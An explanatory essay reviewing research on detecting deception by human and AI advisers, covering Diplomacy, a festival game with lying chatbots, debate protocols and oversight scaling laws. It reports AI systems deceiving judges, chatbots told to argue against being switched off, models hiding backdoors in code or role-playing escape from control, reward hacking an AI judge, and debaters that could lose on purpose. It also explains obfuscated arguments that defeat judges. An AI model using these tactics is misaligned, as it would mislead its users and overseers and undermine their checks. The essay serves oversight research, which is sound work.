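In 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo examined, half of the statements were lies. The 54% figure applies only to that mix, because judges do better on truths than on lies. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of truths in three experiments with 568 people. Accuracy rose linearly with that share, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

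The table applies the average rates to 1,000 statements, first with the usual even split and then with 5% lies.

| | 500 lies | 50 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the judge catches | 235 | about 24 |
| True statements the judge calls lies | 195 | about 370 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 45% | 94% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 60% |
| Accuracy of someone who believes everything | 50% | 95% |

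With 5% lies, the judge's accuracy looks better, but nearly all the accusations are false. A judge who never suspected anyone would be right far more often but would miss every lie, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when lies are rare.

Real judges would probably accuse fewer people if they knew that lies were rare. They would then wrongly accuse fewer honest speakers but miss more lies. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more true statements. Most of the variation between studies came from how suspicious the judges were, not how well they could tell lies from truths.

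### Lies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy gives a more natural mixture of truth and lies. Seven players each control a European country. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once, so a player who promised support can attack instead. A lie in this game is usually about the liar's own plans, which nobody else can look up.

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) asked players to mark their own lies and their suspicions of others as they played. Over twelve games, players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies.

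*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) suggests that players notice few such lies. It collected similar labels in games between people and Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy about as well as a strong human. The human players received 2,276 messages from one another. The senders labelled 45 of these as lies, and the recipients correctly identified five (11%). The detection rate in the laboratory was much higher, at 47%, but the judges there knew that somebody was lying and had to give a verdict on every statement. Diplomacy players have to trust some messages to form alliances.

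The players often suspected the wrong party. They thought Cicero lied more often than the humans did, but the humans broke more of their commitments. A broken commitment isn't always a lie, since a player may have meant a promise and then changed plans. The humans also lied in roughly 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

### Pricing an offer

A Diplomacy player can work out what an ally would gain by lying, even without knowing what the ally intends. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates this calculation. The program extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses part of Cicero to estimate how good each player's position would be if they carried out the proposal or broke it.

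Suppose Italy asks France to move an army away from their border and promises to attack Germany in return. In this invented example, France's position is worth 10 points if it keeps to its own plan and Italy attacks Germany anyway, 13 if it accepts and Italy keeps the promise, and 6 if it accepts and Italy invades. The "bait" is the 3 points France stands to gain by accepting (13 − 10), and the "switch" is the 7 points it loses if Italy betrays it (13 − 6). The "edge" is the 4 points Italy gains from the army's move if it does plan to invade, since its own position is then worth 12 points instead of 8. Wongkamjan and colleagues call an offer with high values on all three "too good to be true".

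A small neural network combines these three numbers with the wording of the message to decide whether to flag it. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from the twelve games, including 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, of which 19 (95%) were lies, and missed the other 61 lies, about three quarters of the total.

The researchers gave the same task to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the state of the board and the moves Cicero predicted. It caught 55% of the lies by flagging 45.5% of all messages, and fewer than one flag in ten was correct. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have done almost as well. The model often treated any difference between a proposal and Cicero's prediction as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has many reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B was small even in 2024, so its failure is weak evidence of what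 the best models of late 2026 could do.

The program that calculates the value of offers caught only 24% of the lies. Of the 61 it missed, 41 proposed no specific moves, so it had nothing to evaluate. Correcting its reading of the others by hand raised the share it caught to only 30%. Because the program detects a motive to lie, it can also flag honest players. Its only false alarm was an offer to Russia from Germany, which kept its word although it could have profited from betraying Russia.

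The method was less precise on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero, where reviewers compared promises with the moves that followed. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and 73% of those flags were correct. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not tested the warnings on people during a game, so nobody knows whether players would heed them.

### Interrogating two AI systems

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, turned lie detection into a detective game and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. The player questions two chatbots about an incident such as a hacked email account. One is instructed to tell the truth, and the other, the culprit, may lie at any time. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and are instructed to persuade the player to keep them switched on. The player can ask each up to four questions and then shuts one off.

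Players shut off the liar in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. This is slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing and close to the average for human liars. Players who used all eight questions did no better than the rest (56.4%).

The players' tactics did not help much. In about two thirds of the games, players asked both chatbots many of the same questions, but this made no significant difference to how often they were right. Players who asked about specific facts, such as times or access logs, were right 53% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. Players who accused a chatbot directly were right 51% of the time, also compared with 60% for those who didn't. Both gaps could be due to chance, and players may have made accusations when they were already confused. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation lets a liar respond with a convincing denial.

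A few players tried asking one chatbot what the other would say. This solves the old riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies, because the answer is predictable. That reasoning didn't apply here, because the dishonest chatbot could tell the truth when that was useful and neither chatbot saw the other's answers.

The liar wrote differently from the honest chatbot. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest chatbot, put questions to the detective three times as often, and gave slightly shorter answers. A simple statistical model using these features and the number of trailing dots identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Always choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, which is still better than the players did.

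The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the researchers fitted the statistical model to games in which they knew who was lying. The players had no such examples, and most had no reason to think that a lying chatbot would hedge. Hedging when lying may also be specific to GPT-4.1 or to these instructions. Claude sounded more certain than the human advisers in Liu and colleagues' quiz, so a judge who had learned at the festival to distrust hesitation could easily have trusted its lies.

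### Reading other people's conversations

People did better in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The participants, who had experience evaluating AI systems, read conversations between a person and an AI assistant and judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The conversations came from earlier tests by Google DeepMind. In one set, the assistant discussed factual questions and sometimes had instructions to defend a wrong answer. In the other, it acted as a tutor and sometimes had a hidden aim, such as getting the student to click a suspicious link or run disguised code.

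| Conversations | One person | Majority of several people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| Tutoring | 78% | 83% | 82% |

The large gap between these scores and 54% overstates participants' skill, because about two thirds of the conversations in each set were deceptive. Someone who answered "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67% on question answering and 64% on tutoring. Participants beat that by only about 6 and 14 points, respectively.

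The scores are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues kept only deceptions that had worked, meaning that the original user had done what the assistant wanted, given up a right answer or become much less sure of it. Lies that fooled one person should be harder for another to spot, but unlike the original users, the readers were asked directly about suspicious behaviour and could search the internet. In the tutoring set, the researchers made the honest conversations by cutting real ones short before any deception began and having another language model write the rest, so some readers may have noticed the difference in style.

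On tutoring, people and GPT-5-mini tended to make different mistakes. People were better at recognising manipulation, and the model was better at recognising technical threats. Xu and colleagues tried to combine these strengths by choosing between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was, but the team scored 82% on both sets, the same as the model alone. The model's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong, so the team could not tell when to use the person's answer instead.

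Dividing the work into smaller checks made the results worse. The researchers had GPT-5-mini break each conversation into subtasks, and people helped with those it was unsure about. The combined answer was wrong on all 11 conversations they tried, which were among the question-answering and tutoring conversations the model had found hardest. The subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant had a hidden motive, so they could miss a tutor that gave good gardening advice while getting a student to run harmful code.

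Winning a game against deceptive opponents is weaker evidence that people can detect lies. In the self-published *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, people won 88% of 605 completed games, but they finished only about a tenth of the games they opened, and the AI opponents mostly attacked one another.

### Checking the claim or reading the speaker?

None of these studies gave judges the same lies and told some to check the claims and others to watch the speaker. The chess players' guesses about their advisers are too few to show which approach works better. The available evidence favours checking the claim when the judge has something to check it against. Diplomacy players can compare an offer with the position on the board, and a program that did so raised few false alarms. The festival players had no logs or witnesses of their own. Asking a chatbot for the time of an email only got them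 another statement from the same chatbot, so it isn't surprising that factual questions failed.

Checking also catches only some kinds of lie. Most of the lies that the Diplomacy program missed contained no definite proposal, and some claims are too hard for the judge to check, such as the reasons given for hard maths problems. Even when a check shows that advice is wrong, the adviser may have made an honest mistake.

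Style was the better guide at the festival, but only for a statistical model trained on labelled lies. Judges would need similar examples from the adviser they are facing, and what they learned would stop helping if the adviser changed its style. A developer could train a dishonest chatbot to hedge no more than an honest one, but a change of style would not make a wrong answer to a maths problem correct.

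## Does a more capable adviser deceive more easily?

An adviser who is far more capable than the judge can make claims the judge cannot check, so extra ability helps a liar when the judge hears no one else. If an equally capable adviser argues the other side, extra ability also helps to expose the lie. Whether the judge ends up better or worse off then depends on whether advisers improve faster at defending false answers or at refuting them. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, better debaters should lead to better judgements as long as they improve at refuting as well as at arguing.

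### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate using human advisers and questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a firm grasp of the concepts but little calculation. In one problem, the task is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. The judges could read the whole question, so the advisers' advantage was that they understood physics better.

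In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Debates in which both sides wrote freely did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges could question the advisers and spent about an hour. The team then mostly looked for ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them, rather than comparing large groups of judges.

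One way to cheat was using words with two meanings. In a debate about the ice, the dishonest adviser argued that once the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more water than it did before, but the water spills over only if the ice and the bubble together displace more, and they don't. Whichever half of the argument the honest adviser attacked, the dishonest adviser could choose the meaning that made that half true. This was hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

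As a remedy, the team let an adviser question a copy of the opponent as it was earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since then, so it can't adapt its answers. Researchers can copy a language model, but for people they had to find a substitute, such as a teammate who has read only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues thought this kind of cross-examination helped.

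### An argument with one hidden flaw

Stricter rules did not stop liars from using a different method, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls an obfuscated argument. The liar presents a long series of plausible claims, at least one of which must be false, but neither adviser knows which one.

Suppose two accountants know from long experience that a planned factory will lose money. The dishonest one draws up 100 estimates of costs and sales, of which 99 are correct and one is wrong by enough to turn the loss into a profit. The honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who has time to check five of the estimates will probably find nothing wrong.

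Now suppose the factory will make a profit and the honest accountant has drawn up 100 correct estimates. The dishonest accountant can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge again checks five estimates and finds nothing. If the judge began by thinking the two situations equally likely, they should now be only 51% sure that the plan is sound.

A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false answer F, the liar picks some statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

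1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false: claim 1 if A is false, or claim 2 if A is true. Barnes and Christiano show that the liar can split each claim in two again so that only one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

Refuting such an argument can take far more ability than making it. Quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserting that none contains a factor. To identify a false assertion, the honest adviser would have to find a factor, which can be much harder than running the test. Making both advisers somewhat more capable won't necessarily help.

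Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest adviser could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because they believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and that judges couldn't tell these from honest arguments, which were also long. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each before they were half written out. The advisers disagreed at most about whether a final claim was certain or 96% likely, too fine a distinction for most judges. But Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

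People may also read too much into a failed search for errors. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, some participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers because they found nothing online that specifically contradicted those answers. That would be reasonable if their research had been likely to reveal a mistake. In the factory example, five checks have only a 5% chance of finding the wrong estimate, so finding nothing should hardly change the judge's mind.

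### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

The honest accountant loses because the judge expects somebody to point to the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that don't require this. One adviser, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a claim whose estimated probability it considers too high or too low and breaks that claim down. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

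The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and earns more for larger errors. In every round but the last, an error means that the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous one. In the last round, it means that the estimate differs from the human judgement.

In the factory example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 estimates is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each estimate then has a 99% chance of being right, and the plan as a whole has no chance of being right. The dishonest prover has to choose the wrong estimate, the only one for which 99% is far off, but it doesn't know which one that is. It will nearly always choose a correct estimate, for which 99% is only one point too low, so it will earn almost nothing.

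But a dishonest estimator can say the same about a sound plan. The honest prover would then earn very little, even though every estimate was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this outcome. Their rules reward an honest prover well only if it can find a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the separate claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Their example of a stable argument is that most studies of a drug show it works. Suppose two thirds of the studies are favourable. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. In the factory plan, by contrast, doubts of 1% about each estimate can add up to certainty that the plan will fail. One bad step also ruins a mathematical proof, so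 Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software.

They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument earns a positive score on average, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can limit what a dishonest prover earns. In theory, then, two matched advisers could become far more capable than the judge without giving the liar an advantage. The definition of stability caused an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, which coauthors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed.

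The proof relies on several assumptions:

- An honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim, not just to the main question.
- People judge the simplest claims correctly.
- The estimator can adapt to the prover's strategy.
- Each round contains only a few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. A real debate would therefore have to divide the factory's 100 estimates into small groups over several rounds.

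The result also concerns average scores over many debates, which researchers would use to train the advisers. A judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular debate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training with a small language model in each role. They took questions from QuALITY and replaced the human judge with larger models. The small models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and how models learn. But the small models had only one billion parameters, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so they may have been too weak for the task.

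### Varying the gap

Testing many skill gaps on people would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually use weaker language models as judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this with nine sets of questions and about five million model calls. They rated debaters by how often each persuaded the judge. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer.

On questions with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly as the debaters became more skilled, and the judge became more accurate. Neither trend was clear on questions without one, where the judge lacked skill instead of information. On these questions, the weakest judge was less accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone, so a judge probably needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate.

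Greater skill did not reliably help the liar more than the honest side in that study. But Kenton and colleagues suspect, as Khan and colleagues do, that training for honesty had made the models poor liars. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) similarly found that, on questions of opinion, models were more persuasive when defending views they already held. In direct comparisons, though, their arguments for the opposite views received higher ratings for quality. Neither result shows how well a model would argue for falsehoods if it were trained to.

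Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly the skills of deceiving and overseeing grow as models become more capable in general. They used Elo ratings, the system on which chess ratings are based. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

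When the overseer and the deceiver have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the deceiver is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins one game in 11.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. Engels and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings as a deceiver and as an overseer in each of four games. They could then estimate how much a model's rating in a role rises for each extra point in its general rating.

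Suppose a deceiver and an overseer are equally good at a game, and then the deceiver's general rating rises by 400 points while the overseer's stays the same. If each general point adds one point of skill at deceiving, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If each adds half a point, it falls to 24%, and if each adds nothing, it stays at 50%.

| Game | Deceiver's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
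|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue before a judge | Judging improved, deceiving stayed level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers | Both improved, detecting faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a program | Both improved, deceiving faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape a company's control in a role-play | Overseeing improved, deceiving stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

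Deceiving may have stayed equally difficult in debate because the same model argued both sides, so a more capable liar faced a more capable opponent. Supporters of debate hope for this balance. The judges improved on three of the four question sets Engels and colleagues tried, and hardly at all on the fourth.

The percentages in the last column are less encouraging. The 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, which wins half the time, though guessing would hardly ever succeed in the other games. The figures are extrapolations from lines fitted to the results, and they assume that people would use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, whenever this improved the odds. Every link has to succeed, so a chain of two links that each work 80% of the time works only 64% of the time.

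The improvement in overseers also doesn't help human judges, who don't become more capable when a company releases a better model. For them, the deceiver's rate of improvement matters most. It was highest in Backdoor Code, where a deceiver had to write a change that passed the program's tests, produced a wrong result on a chosen input and escaped the overseer's notice. More capable models succeeded more often because more of their changes worked, though the working changes were no more likely to escape notice. These models were better at programming rather than at deception, but that still made them more dangerous as deceivers.

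Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive but did not train them to do it. Training can make a model much better at persuading a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it for answers that an AI judge approved of. When the model had no opponent to argue back, the judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with an opponent reduced this problem.

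An opponent does not always remove the problem. *Research update* (2026) reports that debate training raised accuracy but that models also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used newer debaters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and selected the arguments that weaker judges scored highest. Accuracy rose on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Extra rounds of debate helped where the selection began to favour arguments that exploited the judge. Improving both the proposer and the critic worked no better than improving only the proposer, so the critic did not need to improve as well in these tests.

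### What AI judges can show about people

AI judges are useful for comparing rules. Researchers can show the same debate to a dozen judges of different ability, swap the order of the speakers and repeat the experiment overnight. If a liar regularly fools AI judges under a set of rules by hiding one flaw among a thousand claims, human judges with little time would probably face the same difficulty. Both human and AI judges have also done better with debate than with a consultant who lies half the time.

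The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over, because a weak model differs from a person in more than ability. It doesn't get tired or bored, and it may have learned from much the same text as the debaters and so share their mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and suspected that the judges preferred debaters from their own model family. The researchers also think that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained largely to answer questions.

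*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' prior beliefs distorted their ratings of persuasive arguments and their judgments of debates. People's prior beliefs bias their judgments too, but not necessarily on the same subjects or to the same degree.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges became more accurate after reading a debate about little-known technologies, but weaker AI models acting as judges did not. Testing only the models would have suggested that the debates didn't help.

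### A test in which nobody lies

When a judge follows bad advice from a more capable adviser, it is often unclear whether the lie was clever or the judge couldn't tell good advice from bad. A commenter on LessWrong, where the volunteers had organised their chess games, suggested studying the judge's ability separately, using chess engines that never lie.

The player would start with advice from an engine of about their own strength and play enough games to establish a rating for the pair. They would repeat this with stronger engines, each rated about 300 points above the last. Then they would get advice from two engines of different strengths without knowing which was which. In one version, they would see only the move each engine preferred and the score it gave the position. In another, they would also see the moves that each engine expected to follow. In a third, they could use the engines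 however they liked, including playing them against each other.

Suppose a player reaches a rating of 2400 with advice from the stronger engine and 1800 with advice from the weaker one. If they reach nearly 2400 when both advise them, they can tell which advice is better. A rating of about 2100 would suggest they are guessing, as would one close to 1800 if a single bad move usually loses the game. An experimenter could then replace the weaker engine with one that tries to make the player lose, and any further drop in rating would show how much harm deception adds.

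A commenter asked whether people would find it easier to tell an engine rated 1800 from one rated 2100, or an engine rated 2700 from one rated 3300. The second gap is twice as large, but both engines in that pair play far beyond the player's understanding. People might even prefer the weaker engine because its moves look more like their own. The test would take many games, since two engines 300 points apart may recommend equally good moves in most positions. Weak engines also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so the results might not apply to human advisers.

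The commenter had no plans to run the test, and nobody seems to have run it since. The closest study is the one in which tournament players in Lebanon failed to tell good advice from bad. But it had only two advisers, who gave no reasons, so it can't show how the difficulty changes as advisers get stronger or whether explanations would have helped.

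## How far do the results carry over to superhuman AI?

Nobody seems to have tested how people cope with a dishonest adviser that is better than every human at the task and has learned to deceive them. The evidence comes from fellow students, club chess players and language models that often knew less than an expert. With a superhuman adviser, the judge would still be a person, but how much of this evidence applies depends on how different the adviser, the questions and the consequences of a mistake are, and all three could be very different.

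### The judge will still be a person

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers can study human judges without waiting for more powerful machines. Miller and colleagues made a similar case for chess, where powerful machines already exist. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have improved greatly since. Miller and colleagues thought AlphaZero's alien style made it a better model of a future AI than a program that plays like a person, because players would be less inclined to imagine a human mind behind the moves. They expected this advantage to fade as people copied the style.

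Some findings depend mainly on the judge. People believed advisers they knew had a reason to exaggerate, and they grew more confident after hearing a false argument. These effects appeared with human advisers in some experiments and with language models in others, so there is little reason to think they would disappear with a more capable adviser.

Future judges may have different habits and tools from the participants in these experiments. Someone who has followed thousands of good recommendations from a system will probably treat the next one differently from a student who meets an adviser for an hour. Future judges may also have a second AI to help them check the first, which is useful only if the second one is reliable.

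### Judging a proposal and making one

Alex, the judge in the first chess game, found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. He noted that OpenAI's plan for aligning powerful AI relied on a similar assumption, that evaluation is easier than generation, and he didn't think anyone could yet refute it. He also said his success would probably not carry over to a larger skill gap.

The task determines how much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Checking a chess move is harder because the player has to consider the opponent's replies, which is much of the work of choosing a move.

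A dishonest adviser can also choose which bad proposals the judge sees. Suppose a judge rejects 99% of bad proposals. If an adviser drafts 200 of them, the judge can be expected to accept about two. If the adviser can predict which ones, it can present only those, and the judge's skill at rejecting the rest won't help. Khan and colleagues did a small-scale version of this when they selected the most persuasive arguments. An opposing adviser can respond by choosing the best objections, so a judge with only one adviser is more exposed to this tactic.

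Honest advisers keep one advantage as both sides improve, because even a very capable liar can't give a valid proof of a false statement or a genuine quotation that isn't in the text. A more capable honest adviser may find a better quotation or a shorter proof, or suggest a test the judge can carry out. This helps only if such evidence exists and the judge can follow it. On the hard maths problems, giving reasons did not help.

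The story experiments are the best evidence that quotations help, and they resemble some uses of AI more than others. Suppose an AI has read ten years of a company's emails, which the manager could understand but has no time to read. The AI's advantage is an information gap. Two opposed advisers could find the important emails, and the manager could confirm that they were genuine. If the question is instead whether a new type of reactor is safe, the manager could read every document and still be unable to tell, because the AI's advantage is that it understands the subject better. A superhuman adviser would often have both advantages, and the high accuracy of judges in the story debates is little evidence of how they would do against the second.

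### Advisers who all mislead or all make the same mistake

In most experiments with several advisers, the organisers made sure that one was honest. Nobody can guarantee an honest adviser among real AI systems. One reader of the first chess game pointed out that if every adviser were a liar, they could easily agree on a losing move that looks strong. Alex treated unanimous advice as a strong signal, so he would probably have played it.

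Honest systems could cause the same problem if they make the same errors. Suppose three advisers each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in about 98% of cases. If the three are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are right only 80% of the time. A judge who sees only their answers can't tell that the copies' agreement is less reliable.

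Supporters of debate can reply that it doesn't need an honest model. A developer can assign opposite answers to two copies of a model and reward each for winning. One copy then has to defend the right answer, whatever it would have said if asked directly. Khan and colleagues used the same model on both sides, as did Carro and colleagues.

This reply holds only if one of the two answers is right, which a researcher writing a quiz can ensure but a person with a real question often can't. A doctor who asks whether 10 or 20 milligrams of a drug is better will get a debate about the dose, even if the patient shouldn't take the drug at all. Debate also works only if both copies try to win. If they shared an aim that depended on misleading the judge, the copy defending the right answer could argue badly on purpose, and its defeat would look fair to the judge. None of the debate experiments with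 human judges tested this.

### Mistakes and second chances

Many of the liars in these experiments were clumsy. Aphyer, for instance, accidentally saved Alex from a blunder while lying to him. A stronger liar would make fewer such mistakes, but an equally strong honest adviser would also give better advice, so the net effect on the judge is hard to predict.

Aphyer suggested that people may be specialised for games of social deception, so deception could be one of the last skills at which AI surpasses them. Jones and colleagues' results count against this for short conversations, since GPT-5 was much better than human advisers at talking judges into wrong answers. But misleading one person about one puzzle is much easier than keeping up a false identity for hours in front of rivals who are trying to expose it.

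Most of the experiments also let judges continue after a mistake. A student who believed a lie about a maths problem lost 50 cents and went on to the next one. Miller and colleagues point out that developers normally debug software by trial and error, but that this would be disastrous if a powerful AI took control before anyone worked out how to align its goals with ours.

Seeing how earlier advice had turned out also helped judges identify liars. One reader thought this made Alex's situation unrepresentative, and proposed asking about a single move instead. But the same reader expected hindsight to be very valuable in practice. For example, an AI could predict which research ideas a scientist would find promising after a day's thought, and the scientist could check the prediction by thinking for a day. Experiments in which judges soon learn how advice turned out are therefore a reasonable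 guide to routine advice, but a poor guide to irreversible decisions.

### Was Max's confusion part of the test?

After the second chess game, the organiser said that the short time limit and Max's confusion about notation and rules were confounders, outside factors that obscure the effect being studied.

One reader objected that people who ask AI systems for help with AI safety will also be confused and short of time, so these conditions are part of the real problem. Researchers constantly make basic mistakes in algebra and code that could ruin a project even if every adviser were honest, so the experiment should measure how well advisers prevent those mistakes.

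Another reader thought the judge should have some minimum skill. The reader compared giving this task to a complete beginner to asking their grandmother, who had never written code, to do a difficult programming job with AI advice, and said nobody would put her in charge of making AI safe. The objector replied that people may understand the safety of superintelligent AI about as well as the grandmother understands programming, and that the programming job might even be a better test than chess.

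Another criticism was that notation mistakes have nothing to do with deception. The reply was that they still matter when some advisers are lying. Distrust may also cause some of these mistakes. Three honest advisers could have paused the game to teach Max the notation, but an honest adviser among liars might be afraid to suggest a pause because the judge could suspect a trick.

The organiser conceded that the short time limit was part of the design and that "confounder" was not the best word for it, but still thought a longer game would be more realistic. The organiser did not accept the argument about notation and rules, arguing that people working on AI safety know what their goal is, even if they may not know how to reach it.

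A control group with three honest advisers could settle much of this dispute. Suppose beginners won 60 of 100 games with that advice and 25 of 100 when two of the three advisers lied, under the same time limit. The lies would account for the 35 fewer wins, including any games lost because distrust kept the honest adviser from clearing up the beginners' confusion. If beginners won only five games in each condition, that would suggest they struggle to use expert advice at all, but it would show almost nothing about deception.

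### Liars with aims of their own

In most of the experiments with language models, researchers told the model to argue for a wrong answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such a model may be a poor example of the danger. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief because doing so serves a further purpose.

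They compare this with deception in animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. One way to distinguish the last two is to see how each responds when the other party is plainly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining has probably just learned a habit, whereas a poker player would change tactics.

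It is often unclear whether a model that lies on instruction intends to deceive anyone, as a bluffing poker player does. In one test, the model's instructions cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture as well as his false assurances, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether they would expect to see such instructions in real use, the newer and larger models mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The model may therefore have been playing a role, with no intention of fooling anyone.

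In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that was really trying to deceive the user would not have disclosed this.

The motive for a lie may make little difference to a judge reading a particular false argument. Claude's story about Darwin sailing on the Endeavour would be just as plausible if Claude had made it up for its own reasons. The rates at which people followed assigned lies are therefore good evidence of how well such arguments can mislead people.

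But motive does affect when a system lies. Jones and colleagues chose which questions their models had to lie about. One was the sourdough puzzle, on which GPT-4.5 often gave up. A system with its own aims could tell the truth on that puzzle and lie only on questions the judge can't check. The paid human advisers in some experiments did choose when to lie, but many passed up profitable lies, perhaps out of guilt. Nobody knows whether an AI system with a reason to deceive would show similar restraint.

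Lies may also look different depending on their motive. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector developed on simple or role-played deception may not detect strategic deception. The detector that Wen and colleagues tested similarly failed on a model that had learned to mislead through training. The hedging words that exposed the lying chatbot at the Italian science festival could also be specific to that setting.

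AI advisers are easier to catch than people in one respect, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The chess players could not see their advisers' reasoning. In the most sophisticated examples of deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025, the models still relied on written reasoning. This advantage may not last, because more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning or may learn to disguise it.

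### Proofs that nobody has to trust

By 2026, AI systems were producing mathematics that few people could judge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. One is a 199-page proof that limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

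OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A Lean proof consists of steps so basic that the computer can verify each one mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the purpose is to remove expertise and persuasion from the process.

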